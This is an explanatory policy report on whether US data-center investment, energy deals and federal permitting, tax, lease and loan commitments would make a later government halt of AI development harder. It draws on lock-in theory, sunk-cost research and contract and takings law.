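# Data center investment and energy commitments as obstacles to halting AI

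## How could building data centers make AI harder to halt?

The United States is in a construction boom in data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and the power plants, grid connections and chips they need. Much of the money for this buildout comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Their capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) should reach about 2 percent of US GDP in 2026, according to *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026. That is more than double the share spent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, and about the same as the share spent on railroads in the 1860s. The federal government supports the buildout through permits, land, tax rules and finance.

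A later government that decided to halt AI development would have to do so with the data centers already built. The worry is that the buildout makes this decision politically harder for whoever is in office, so that support for it today limits the choices of leaders who have not yet been elected.

### What a halt would stop

An AI data center is a large building full of servers. Their chips, mostly graphics processing units, do many simple calculations at once, and fast network cables join thousands of them to work on one problem. Cooling equipment removes the heat. Transformers, backup generators and a high-voltage grid connection are outside, and some sites have their own gas turbines. A campus is several such buildings on one plot. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity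 in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the global total. The agency expects that use to more than double by 2030.

The chips in AI data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model, and a single run for a leading model can use as much energy as thousands of households do in a year. Inference runs a finished model each time someone uses it. Much of the hardware can do both, and the distinction has become less clear because developers now also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer before it replies.

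Here, a halt means a government-enforced stop, national or international, to the development of more capable AI systems. The simplest version would restrict training and leave finished models running, though stricter versions could limit inference or close whole sites. A data center moratorium, by contrast, is a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers. Companies under a moratorium could still train new models in their existing data centers and install better chips there. During a halt, they could in principle keep building data centers to serve existing models.

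The two policies also affect existing owners differently. If demand for computing holds up, a moratorium makes existing data centers more valuable by making them scarcer, whereas a halt removes whatever part of their value depended on future models. An owner might not mind a moratorium but fight hard against a halt. So a town's or voter's support for one policy is weak evidence of support for the other.

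### The lock-in claim, step by step

Lock-in is a condition in which earlier choices make a change of course costlier than it would otherwise have been. Costlier does not mean impossible, although people who use the word often slide from the first to the second. Applied to AI, the claim is a chain:

1. Public support makes data centers and power plants cheaper or less risky to build, so companies build more of them than they would have done alone.
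2. The construction leaves behind assets whose value depends on demand for AI computing, and people who depend on those assets: shareholders, lenders, utilities, electricians, towns that collect the property tax.
3. A halt would cut the value of the assets and some of the incomes. In the worst case it would leave stranded assets, meaning assets that lose most of their value before the end of their expected life because policy, technology or demand changed.
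4. The people who stand to lose fight the halt, or officials see the damage coming and drop the idea before anyone has to fight.
5. The political price of a halt therefore ends up higher than it would have been without the support.

Any step in this argument could be wrong. Companies might have built nearly as much without federal help, in which case the lock-in is real but federal policy did little to cause it. The assets might keep most of their value under a halt that still allows inference. Those who would lose from a halt might be too scattered to act together, or might want different things. The buildout also creates opponents as well as supporters.

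The best-known version of the argument from the industry's critics is that AI firms want to be "too big to fail", which is a slightly different claim. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, made it in 2025. The phrase comes from banking, where it describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that the government has to rescue it. In the institute's account, the companies chose to pursue better AI through scale, and spent so much that they now need that choice to pay off. The seven biggest technology stocks make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, so the outcome now matters to the whole stock market. The companies then ask for public help with chips, sites and power, and get it because both political parties treat AI as a national priority. The public ends up paying for the infrastructure for years,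 through taxes or electricity bills, and the same few firms stay dominant.

This account of how private bets become public commitments is plausible, but the 30 percent figure overstates the exposure. The seven companies include Apple and Tesla, and much of the group's market value comes from phones, advertising, online shopping and cars. A bigger problem is that the institute was writing about lock-in to a handful of firms and to very large models, and did not discuss a halt. A government could be committed to keeping Microsoft solvent and still forbid it to train a more capable model, especially if the government compensated the company.

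### Money already spent

Politicians defending a big project tend to cite what it has cost so far. Doing so mixes up three things: money that can't be recovered whether or not the project stops, value that stopping would destroy, and the political strength of whoever would lose that value.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover, so it should not count for or against stopping. People find this hard to accept. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival started selling another radar-invisible plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last tenth of the money to finish its own plane. A separate group of 60 read the same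 story, except that the company had not started and was deciding whether to spend its last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of them said it should.

The two groups faced different choices, because the first could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million and the second could not. Arkes and Blumer tried another version in which the unstarted plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 students wanted to build it, but that version raised the remaining cost as well as the plane's quality. So part of the gap may be good sense, because a nearly finished plane is cheap to finish, and the same reasoning applies to a half-built data center.

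Their theater experiment does not have this problem. They randomly assigned discounts to people buying season tickets at Ohio University, then counted ticket stubs. People who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, against about 3.3 for those who had paid less, even though everyone held the same tickets. The evidence is limited, since the experiment included only 54 people. The difference had also vanished by the second half of the season, and an effect that fades within a year is a weaker barrier to halting AI than a lasting one.

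The variant most relevant to politics is probably the one in which the airline belonged to somebody else, since voters and legislators mostly judge other people's spending. In that variant, 37 of 58 students wanted the company to finish its plane when it had already spent money on it, against 2 of 37 when it had spent nothing. The effect was weaker than when students imagined themselves as the company's president, but still strong. Taking economics courses made no difference, even when an economics professor handed out a similar question in class to students who had studied sunk costs that semester.

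Arkes and Blumer also collected examples from politics. In 1981 Senator Denton defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway on the ground that $1.1 billion had already been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer point out that the senators who used this argument may have had other motives, but evidently expected it to persuade. A nuclear industry executive of the same period described lock-in as a business strategy. He said that "no administration would abort a $200 billion national investment in nuclear energy", and concluded that the industry should get plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed.

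### What a halt would destroy

Underneath the fallacy there is a real loss. Write *C* for what the assets are worth if AI development continues: the present value of everything they will earn from now on, minus whatever the owner still has to spend to earn it. Write *H* for what they are worth under a halt, worked out the same way. The loss from the halt is

*L* = *C* − *H*

The owner's loss from a halt does not depend on the original outlay, *I*. Over the whole life of the project, the owner's result is *C* − *I* if development continues and *H* − *I* if it does not. The difference is (*C* − *I*) − (*H* − *I*) = *C* − *H*, because the two *I*s cancel. A company that paid $50 billion for a campus would lose the same amount from a halt as a company that bought an identical one for $5 billion at a bankruptcy sale.

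A ban can therefore cause only a small loss even after enormous spending. When the US telecommunications boom collapsed in 2002, only 2.7 percent of the country's fiber-optic lines were in use, as *AI's Political Impact* recounts, and the industry had run up debts of about $1 trillion. Banning the use of the remaining fiber that year would have destroyed far less value than the fiber had cost, because most of that value had already been lost in the collapse. There would still have been some loss, since demand eventually caught up.

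A hypothetical campus costs $50 billion, with $30 billion for chips and $20 billion for buildings and power equipment. The owner writes off the chips evenly over 5 years, at $6 billion a year, and the buildings and power equipment over 25 years, at $0.8 billion a year. The book value, which is what remains after these write-offs, can stand in for *C*. After three years, it is $12 billion for the chips and $17.6 billion for the buildings and power equipment, for a total of $29.6 billion. A halt that removes a quarter of that value would cost the owner $7.4 billion, and one that closes the campus with nothing recoverable would cost the full $29.6 billion.

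| Years since opening | Chips | Buildings and power | Book value | Loss if a halt removes a quarter | Loss if the campus closes with nothing recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.0bn | $20.0bn | $50.0bn | $12.5bn | $50.0bn |
| 1 | $24.0bn | $19.2bn | $43.2bn | $10.8bn | $43.2bn |
| 3 | $12.0bn | $17.6bn | $29.6bn | $7.4bn | $29.6bn |
| 5 | $0 | $16.0bn | $16.0bn | $4.0bn | $16.0bn |

Opponents of the halt are most likely to cite the figure of $50 billion. By year three, that figure is about two thirds higher than even the worst case and nearly seven times as high as the milder case.

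The loss also shrinks quickly as the chips age, but it grows again when the owner replaces them. If the owner buys another $30 billion worth in year five, the book value rises from $16 billion to $46 billion. A government therefore can't count on waiting to reduce the loss as long as the owner keeps buying chips.

Book value only roughly approximates the owner's loss. Old chips can bring in more than their book value suggests during a boom, and they bring in less during a glut or after a much better chip comes out. The country's loss also differs from the owner's. If a data center closes, for example, the gas plant that supplied it may be able to sell its electricity to someone else. *L* also leaves out the benefits of a halt. If the government is right that further development is dangerous, the harm avoided should be weighed against *L*.

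The political trouble a loss causes depends on its size, who bears it, and whether they can act together. If the $7.4 billion loss fell on one company with a large Washington office, that company would launch a lobbying campaign. If the same loss were spread over 50 million people with retirement accounts, it would come to $148 each, which most of them would not notice in a normal month on the stock market.

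### Why early choices stick

The modern theory of lock-in began with technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses the example of an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, but each does better on the side that most others use. Eventually one side, not necessarily the better one, gets ahead by chance and the remaining drivers adopt it. After that, no small inducement to an individual driver will change the outcome.

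In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. The first kind has a natural preference for A, worth *d* to each buyer, and the second kind prefers B. Each earlier sale of a technology adds *r* to its value for a buyer of the first kind, an effect economists call increasing returns. These buyers switch to B once its lead in past sales exceeds *d*/*r*. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, they switch when B is more than five sales ahead. From then on both kinds buy only B, so its lead keeps growing. In a later version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result.

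Arthur's model fits the competition between approaches to AI well. Chips, software, engineers' skills and investors' habits have all developed around very large models, and each new data center makes the next one easier to design and finance, so a rival approach built on small models starts well behind. The model fits a halt less well. Its buyers have to choose some technology because their old equipment has worn out, whereas a halt would mean choosing none. Small nudges also fail in the model, but a government with the power to ban can move everybody at once, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one morning.

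So the harder obstacle is political, since a government might not dare to use that power. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) applies Arthur's idea about technologies to public policies. It describes policy feedback, in which an existing policy affects later politics by creating groups that defend or attack it. Policies often give out benefits, which Pierson calls "spoils", and the people who receive them organize to keep them. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organized to demand better ones. They had become a constituency, a group whose income, jobs, tax revenue or savings depend on a policy and which can act politically to protect it.

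Pierson adopted four conditions that Arthur found to favor lock-in: high set-up costs, gains from learning by doing, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations, which arise because people want to back the winner. The data center buildout seems to meet all four. The last may be the most important, since companies and utilities are building now for demand they expect later, and partly because they see their competitors building.

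Pierson's most useful example for AI is pensions, because it compares two countries. US Social Security pays today's retirees out of today's workers' contributions. To replace it with private savings accounts, one generation of workers would have to pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Pierson argues that this left Ronald Reagan unable to carry out any major privatization. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain did shift retirement income toward private provision. It could do so because Britain's earnings-related scheme was still immature and few people had yet arranged their lives around it. On this view, the number of people who have made commitments they cannot take back matters more than the amount of money spent. Examples in AI would be a county that has borrowed against future data center taxes, or a utility that has finished a gas plant for a single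 customer.

Pierson (2000) wrote that some courses of action, once begun, can be almost impossible to reverse. In an earlier, more cautious article, he said that examples of feedback on interest groups were easy to find but that nobody knew how common it was. He also noted that lock-in often appears as an absence of conflict, because the alternative has dropped off the agenda, which makes it hard to measure. A government that never considers an AI halt looks the same from outside whether the data center buildout has constrained it or it does not want a halt.

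The closest precedent in physical infrastructure is fossil fuel. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies became stuck with fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together, forming what he called a "techno-institutional complex". Power stations, regulators, engineering skills and sunk investments support one another, so changing one disturbs the rest. Unruh (2002) thought escape might take a push from outside the system. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, argue that the problem is especially persistent because of large capital costs and long-lived infrastructure.

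By that standard, the buildout's power plants look a lot like the carbon case because they last for decades, but its chips, which make up most of the cost of the hypothetical campus above, do not. The power plants are also the part least specific to AI, because other customers can use the electricity, so a new gas plant may well lock a region into gas without locking it into AI.

Public investment in electricity can also increase the amount of AI activity that a halt would have to stop. In Gui and Dai's mathematical model, a policymaker decides how much renewable capacity to build for AI, and a developer then decides how capable an AI system to build. If the market value of extra capability rises at least as fast as the energy it requires, the developer pushes to the frontier regardless, and the new clean power can go into more AI while fossil plants keep running. The model covers a single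 period and doesn't include a government considering a halt, so it addresses how much AI activity there would be to stop, but not how hard it would be to stop.

### Owners against owners

None of these theories explains very well who wins when a threatened industry comes into conflict with the people it harms. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) tries to. It divides asset owners into those whose assets cause climate change, such as oil fields, and those whose assets are threatened by it, such as coastal property. Any policy that protects one group's assets lowers the value of the other's, so the two groups fight over policy.

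The important assumption is that the more valuable an asset is, the more political power its owners have. Owners can spend money on lobbying, and officials are reluctant to damage an important asset even when its owners don't lobby. According to Colgan and colleagues, fossil fuel companies hardly needed to fight environmentalists in the early years of climate politics because the companies were so important to the economy. Policy also changes asset values, so winning one policy fight makes the next one easier to win.

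If the theory is applied to AI instead of oil, the first camp includes chip owners, AI developers, landlords and lenders. Their power grows with the buildout, whether or not they lobby. Under the same theory, a market crash that wiped out half the value of AI assets would weaken the AI lobby and make a halt easier. The "too big to fail" argument, by contrast, implies that a crash would make the government even more anxious to prop the industry up.

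The second camp is harder to picture, but it might include workers whom AI replaces, households whose electricity bills rise and, if the warnings about dangerous AI are correct, everybody. Large groups with such diffuse interests usually struggle to organize. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe that owners harmed by climate change have mostly failed to mobilize, although the theory predicts that they would. Banks and insurers exposed to the damage still finance fossil fuels, ski resorts have rarely become centers of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal states keep voting for parties that deny the problem. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet. People who live near data centers have organized much faster, though mostly against the data centers rather than against AI.

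Colgan and colleagues also raise the possibility of compensating the losers. Their historical analogy is slavery. The British Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and a civil war followed. The analogy suggests that compensation can be effective and still be hard to accept morally. In practice, owners who expect a better offer later will refuse the present one, and a government that promised in advance to fully compensate AI investors after a halt would encourage them to build more.

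### Where a buildout weakens its own defenses

The theories so far mostly explain why policies last, but many do not. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, warn that new policies do not automatically create constituencies that protect them. Some policies never take hold, and others provoke a reaction that destroys them. In Pierson's example of such a reaction, the wave of US regulation in the early 1970s hit so many industries at once that companies that had seldom cooperated began working together, and business organizations formed or revived to fight it.

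Political scientists describe three ways a policy can undermine itself. It can impose losses that organized groups did not expect. It can give ambitious politicians a reason to campaign against it, because voters feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. And more alternatives can emerge over time, so that the policy no longer looks like the only option.

Public opposition and alternatives that need less computing could both weaken support for the data center buildout. People who never thought about data centers start to when their electricity bills rise, and a candidate for governor can campaign on the issue. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones with far less computing. In response, investors cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by $589 billion.

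These reactions, though, undermine data center construction, not necessarily AI development. A voter who is angry about electricity bills may be satisfied with a moratorium on construction, or with a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power. Cheaper training methods weaken the case for giant campuses, but they also make AI development easier to continue and probably harder to police. The buildout could lose much of its public support without a halt to AI becoming more likely.

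The other counter-argument reverses the lock-in claim and holds that sunk investment gives the government leverage over the company. Before a company builds, it can go elsewhere, so governments compete for it with tax breaks and cheap land. Once it has built, it cannot easily leave, and the government can raise its taxes, reopen the terms for land and power or, in the extreme case, seize the site. This is called the "obsolescing bargain" because the company's original deal goes out of date. *AI's Political Impact* applies the idea to data centers and chip factories, mainly with developing countries in mind.

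Whether that holds for the United States depends a good deal on what the government wants. A government that wants more investment has to keep its rules predictable, because companies that fear sudden changes demand higher returns, commit for shorter periods or don't invest. Chips wear out in a few years, so the government needs the same companies to keep investing, and they never fully lose their bargaining power. Their threat to stop investing gives them much less leverage over a government that wants AI development to stop.

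The host government could lose leverage if the company moved. The building and grid connection have to stay where they are, but the chips can be moved, and they made up $30 billion of the original $50 billion in the hypothetical campus. A government imposing a national halt would therefore probably need export controls on chips to keep its leverage, while an international halt would leave fewer places to take them. The government also gives up some leverage to the company if it signs a long contract or grants a property right that the courts will enforce.

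## What has Washington committed, and could a later government undo it?

Contracts and property rights can constrain a later government, but most federal support for the data center buildout takes forms that are easier to undo. A president can revoke some of it in a day, and Congress can repeal most of the rest.

Ending the support is also separate from halting AI. Revoking a permitting order would leave every existing data center running, and Congress could ban the training of more capable models without revoking any permits. For each commitment, it therefore matters both how hard it is to withdraw and whether it would block a halt or make the government pay for one.

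### Orders a president can revoke

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about as much as 80,000 homes use. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip supplies for these projects can qualify too.

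The order directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and advance purchase agreements. But a president can't appropriate money, so any aid has to come from funds Congress has already provided.

The order also offers relief from environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), federal agencies must study the effects of a "major federal action" before they approve it. The order presumes that financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost is not a major federal action. A $10 billion campus could therefore get $4.9 billion in federal aid without the aid itself triggering a review. Agencies also had to look for categories of data center work to exempt from review, and to offer federal land.

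Agencies took Trump's order seriously. The Permitting Council, the federal office that tracks large projects, named it as a priority for staff who kept working through a government shutdown (*Supporting Permitting Efforts During a Lapse in Appropriations*, 2025). But a later president could revoke the order, just as it revoked the one on AI infrastructure that President Biden had signed six months earlier, in January 2025.

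Emergency orders that keep old power plants running expire unless the Energy Department renews them, so a later government could let them lapse. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order a plant to run during an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days before the department has to renew it. In May 2025 the department used this power on the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before it was due to close, and it renewed the order in August and November. Growing demand from data centers is part of the department's case for such orders, although the electricity goes to everyone on the grid.

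Guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is about as easy to withdraw. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the agency exempted "islanded" power sources, such as gas plants that supply a data center without connecting to the grid, from rules on pollutants that cause acid rain. A new administration could publish a different reading of the rules, but the owner of a gas plant built in the meantime would have a strong reason to fight it. The lock-in would therefore come from the plant rather than the guidance.

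### The tax write-off

The tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of chips and most other equipment in the year they start using it, instead of over several years. The deduction does not cover most of the cost of a data center's building. Congress made it permanent only in the sense that it has no expiry date.

The sums look enormous at first. Take the hypothetical campus with $30 billion of chips. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, an immediate deduction saves the owner $6.3 billion in tax in the first year. But the owner would have got the same deductions later anyway. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, the owner deducts 20 percent of the cost in the first year, then 32, 19.2, 11.52, 11.52 and 5.76 percent. Discounted at 8 percent a year, those deductions are worth 87.6 percent of an immediate one. The real gain is

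0.21 × (1 − 0.876) × $30 billion ≈ $0.78 billion

or about 2.6 percent of what the chips cost. That is a useful subsidy, but it is an eighth of the headline figure.

Congress could repeal the provision for future purchases without owing anyone compensation. Owners have to replace their chips every few years, so repeal would start to affect them fairly soon. It would make new chips slightly more expensive but would not stop anyone from training a model.

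### The permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, would be harder to undo than any of the orders. Repealing it would take a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign. Most of the act concerns energy projects in general, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI data centers running.

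Agencies now have tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and permit decisions, and applicants can go to court to enforce them. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, analyzed a version of it in October. Under that version, the head of an agency that misses a deadline may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency has finished, and senior career staff involved in the review must spend at least half their working week on it. Bookbinder questions whether the Constitution allows this. The amended bill keeps the travel restriction.

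The act also makes it harder to challenge a project in court:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, where they used to have six years.
- Only people who commented during the public comment period can sue.
- A court that finds a review inadequate can send it back for correction but can't cancel the project's approval, so construction can continue in the meantime.

Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The act also extends the term of nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act, which cover routine work in wetlands and streams, from five years to ten.

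These changes have less practical effect than they seem to. Bookbinder, who thinks the act guts NEPA, concedes that 150 days is plenty of time for anyone who followed the review. Courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor study, because the agency usually reached the same decision again, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to defer heavily to agencies. More cases will now start in the appeals courts, although lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt this guarantees quicker results. The larger effect may be on organizing, because, as Bookbinder points out, a slow review gave opponents time to find each other and educate the public.

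The deal's transmission provisions aim to get more long-distance lines built. The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from a think tank that favors faster construction, lists new rules for lines between regions, quicker connection of new power plants and wider use of equipment that gets more out of existing lines. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) also included a section prohibiting rights of first refusal, which let an established utility claim a new line before competitors can bid.

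The new act reduces states' power to block or delay some projects. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state can refuse to certify that a federally permitted project meets the state's water standards, and states have stopped pipelines this way. The new act raises the standard of evidence for these decisions. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to study this provision, and the firm judged the new standards meaningful but "by no means insurmountable". The new act also reduces states' ability to delay certain interstate power lines.

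The act makes data centers more expensive in one respect, because federal regulators must require large ones to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, that they will contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The extra $3.5 billion a year is small next to the industry's AI investment, which is running at about 2 percent of GDP, or roughly $600 billion a year. The act also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately and gives local governments technical help with assessing proposed projects.

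None of this gives a developer the right to build a data center. Liu and colleagues report that the great majority of data centers stand on private land, where developers need state and local approval. A county can still refuse to rezone a field, and a state can impose a moratorium. The act mainly affects the power lines, pipelines and power plants around a data center. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) similarly concludes that the bill helps the industry but isn't wholly favorable to it.

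### Permits that a later president can't easily pull

The part of the act titled "Project Certainty" comes closest to lock-in in the strict sense. Senate Democrats insisted on it because Trump had revoked permits for wind farms and tried to stop offshore wind projects during construction. Its wording protects all technologies equally (Heatmap, *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill*, 2026), so it would also restrain a Democratic president who wanted to stop a gas pipeline.

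Section 1401 prohibits federal agencies from revoking or changing a permit in a way that would prevent a project from being built or running at normal capacity, except in listed circumstances. Seventeen state attorneys general warned of "locking future administrations into maintaining unlawful authorizations". *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (Pontecorvo, 2026) reported that the original text would have exempted fully permitted projects from all future regulations, apparently because of a drafting error.

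The Senate then amended the section. ENR and EPW Democrats, the minority members of the Senate's energy and environment committees, summarized the changes:

- A project gets protection only once it has all the federal permits it needs.
- Agencies may act against a permit because of harm to human health or the environment.
- Agencies may act against a permit under any applicable law or regulation.
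- The section does not limit authority under any other law, compact or treaty.
- A developer must prove bad faith to collect additional damages.

The consequences for a halt depend on how the government imposes it. A new statute against training more capable models would be an applicable law. Congress could also override section 1401, since an ordinary statute can't bind a later Congress. An international halt under a treaty could rely on the clause on treaties, though it would probably need its own legislation to be enforceable in the United States. A training ban also need not affect permits, since a gas plant's air permit remains valid even if its biggest customer stops buying electricity.

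The section would hinder a president who tried to halt AI without a new law by canceling the permits of the power plants that supply it. The president might argue that AI development harms human health, but a court might well answer that the harm has to come from the power plant. Trump's experience with wind farms is discouraging for such a president. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that judges have doubted that national security required him to stop construction, and that some suggested the government was not acting in good faith.

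A president who wanted a national data center moratorium would have a similar problem. Most data centers need few federal permits, so the president would have little to withhold. Withholding permits for the power lines could break the act's rules against unreasonable delay and against bad-faith denials of particular kinds of project. Before the act, agencies had quieter methods, such as stalling a project by never declaring its application complete, according to Institute for Progress' *How to create real permitting certainty*.

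If a developer wins in court, taxpayers may have to pay. The Congressional Budget Office's preliminary estimate put the bill's cost below $1 billion, but it left out such payouts, as Bureaucracy Times' *Under $1 Billion, Unless Somebody Wins a Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The money could come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays court judgments against the United States without a new vote in Congress. The amended section also requires settlement money to go toward constructing the disputed project, so a government that wanted to pay a developer to abandon it would have to find another legal route.

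It is hard to guess how often developers would sue. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* notes that many developers have other projects before the same agencies and may not want to antagonize them.

### Land, loans and shares

Washington can use leases and loans to make promises that cost money to break. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October. Developers pay for construction, so the government mainly contributes land and easier permitting.

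How far such a lease binds the government depends on its terms. By statute, a military lease must let the military department revoke it at any time, unless the department decides that omitting this clause serves national defense or the public interest. A developer about to spend $50 billion will ask for that exception, and so will its lenders. But the government can ask for terms of its own. In 2025 the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, proposed that leases of federal land require data centers to report how much their equipment is used. A lease could as easily allow the government to suspend training on the site.

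The largest promises have been for nuclear power. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years. A month earlier the government had announced a partnership with Westinghouse and its owners to build at least $80 billion of new reactors, in return for a share of Westinghouse's future profits. The partnership was an outline and still needed binding contracts, so the $80 billion is a poor guide to what a later government would owe.

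Congress also funds a wider lending program, "Energy Dominance Financing", which guarantees loans for energy infrastructure. The Senate's energy committee proposed $660 million for it, according to Axios' *Public-lands sales, faster permitting included in Senate GOP plan* (2025), and the final law provided $1 billion. The loans can total far more, because this kind of appropriation covers expected losses and running costs, not the full amount lent.

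A halt could cost the Treasury money on loans the government has already paid out, even though it would not breach them, because a borrower that loses its main customer may default. The risk is modest for a nuclear plant with a grid connection, since other customers want the power.

The government also has a financial interest in the industry. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The stake doesn't commit the government to letting AI development continue, and the government can sell it. But a halt that hurt chipmakers would reduce the stake's value by an amount the Treasury could estimate. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to attach enforceable conditions to any federal investment in AI firms and to rule out a bailout in advance.

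| Instrument | Who can end it | What ending it would cost the government |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 order on data center permitting | The president, in a day | Nothing |
| EPA guidance on off-grid plants | The EPA | Nothing directly |
| Emergency orders for old plants | The Energy Department, by not renewing them | Nothing directly |
| Immediate tax write-off | Congress | Nothing, for future purchases |
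| Permitting law of December 2026 | Congress | Little, although pulling permits while it is in force could mean damages |
| Government shares in Intel | The government, by selling | Any fall in the share price |
| Loans already paid out | The borrower, by repaying | Losses if a halt causes a default |
| Leases and binding promises of finance | The agency, within the contract's terms | Refunds or damages |

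### What it costs to break a contract

The leading case on broken federal promises is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings banks were failing, and the government did not have the money to pay off their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones by letting them count the amount by which a failed bank's liabilities exceeded its assets as an asset of their own, called "supervisory goodwill", and write it off over decades. In 1989 Congress largely stopped banks from counting this goodwill. Several banks that had been sound under the old rules were left short of capital, and regulators seized some of them.

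The Supreme Court left the 1989 law in place but held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress could still change banking policy, but the government had taken on the financial risk of a change.

The government can defend against claims like these under the sovereign acts doctrine. In the classic case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army, and another part of the government then stopped railroads from carrying silk. The price had fallen by the time his silk could be shipped. He recovered nothing, because the embargo was a general public measure and not a way of escaping his contract. The defense failed in *Winstar*, where the lead opinion found that Congress had the government's own promises in mind when it passed the 1989 law.

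A training ban that applied to every AI developer would closely resemble the silk embargo. It would hurt a company leasing Energy Department land in the same way as one that owned its site. That could change if the lease promised compensation for changes in AI law, or if the ban singled out tenants on federal land. So the wording of the contracts agencies are signing now matters more than the number of acres they cover.

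Damages also tend to be lower than companies hope. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, won $909 million at trial in 1999, but an appeals court threw out that award and the bank ended up with $381 million. Courts are reluctant to award speculative profits, and the profits of an AI model that nobody has trained yet are highly speculative. An oil case from 2000 suggests a simpler remedy, which is a refund. After a new law held up drilling off North Carolina, the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the $156 million that two companies had paid for their leases, but the companies received nothing for the oil they might have found.

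The federal government has repeatedly failed to keep its promise to collect spent nuclear fuel. Under a 1982 law, the Energy Department signed contracts to start collecting the fuel from nuclear plants by January 1998. Utilities paid fees for this service, but the department has never collected the fuel. They have repeatedly sued for the cost of storing it themselves, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion. In the most recent case, an appeals court upheld a $145 million judgment and refused to let the department subtract gains in a ratepayers' trust fund, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026).

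The spent-fuel case is rather weak evidence for lock-in. More than $10 billion in damages did not force any president to open a waste site. The Judgment Fund paid the money out gradually, and few voters noticed. A government that broke data center leases might find the bill just as bearable, though a halt would bring all the claims at once, from companies with much more at stake.

### When a halt would count as taking property

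Most AI companies have no government contract to sue under, so they would turn to the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts use several tests to decide whether a taking has occurred, and which one applies would depend on how the halt was designed.

If officials seized the chips, the government would almost certainly owe their market value. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property. For the hypothetical campus in its third year, the payment could be around $12 billion.

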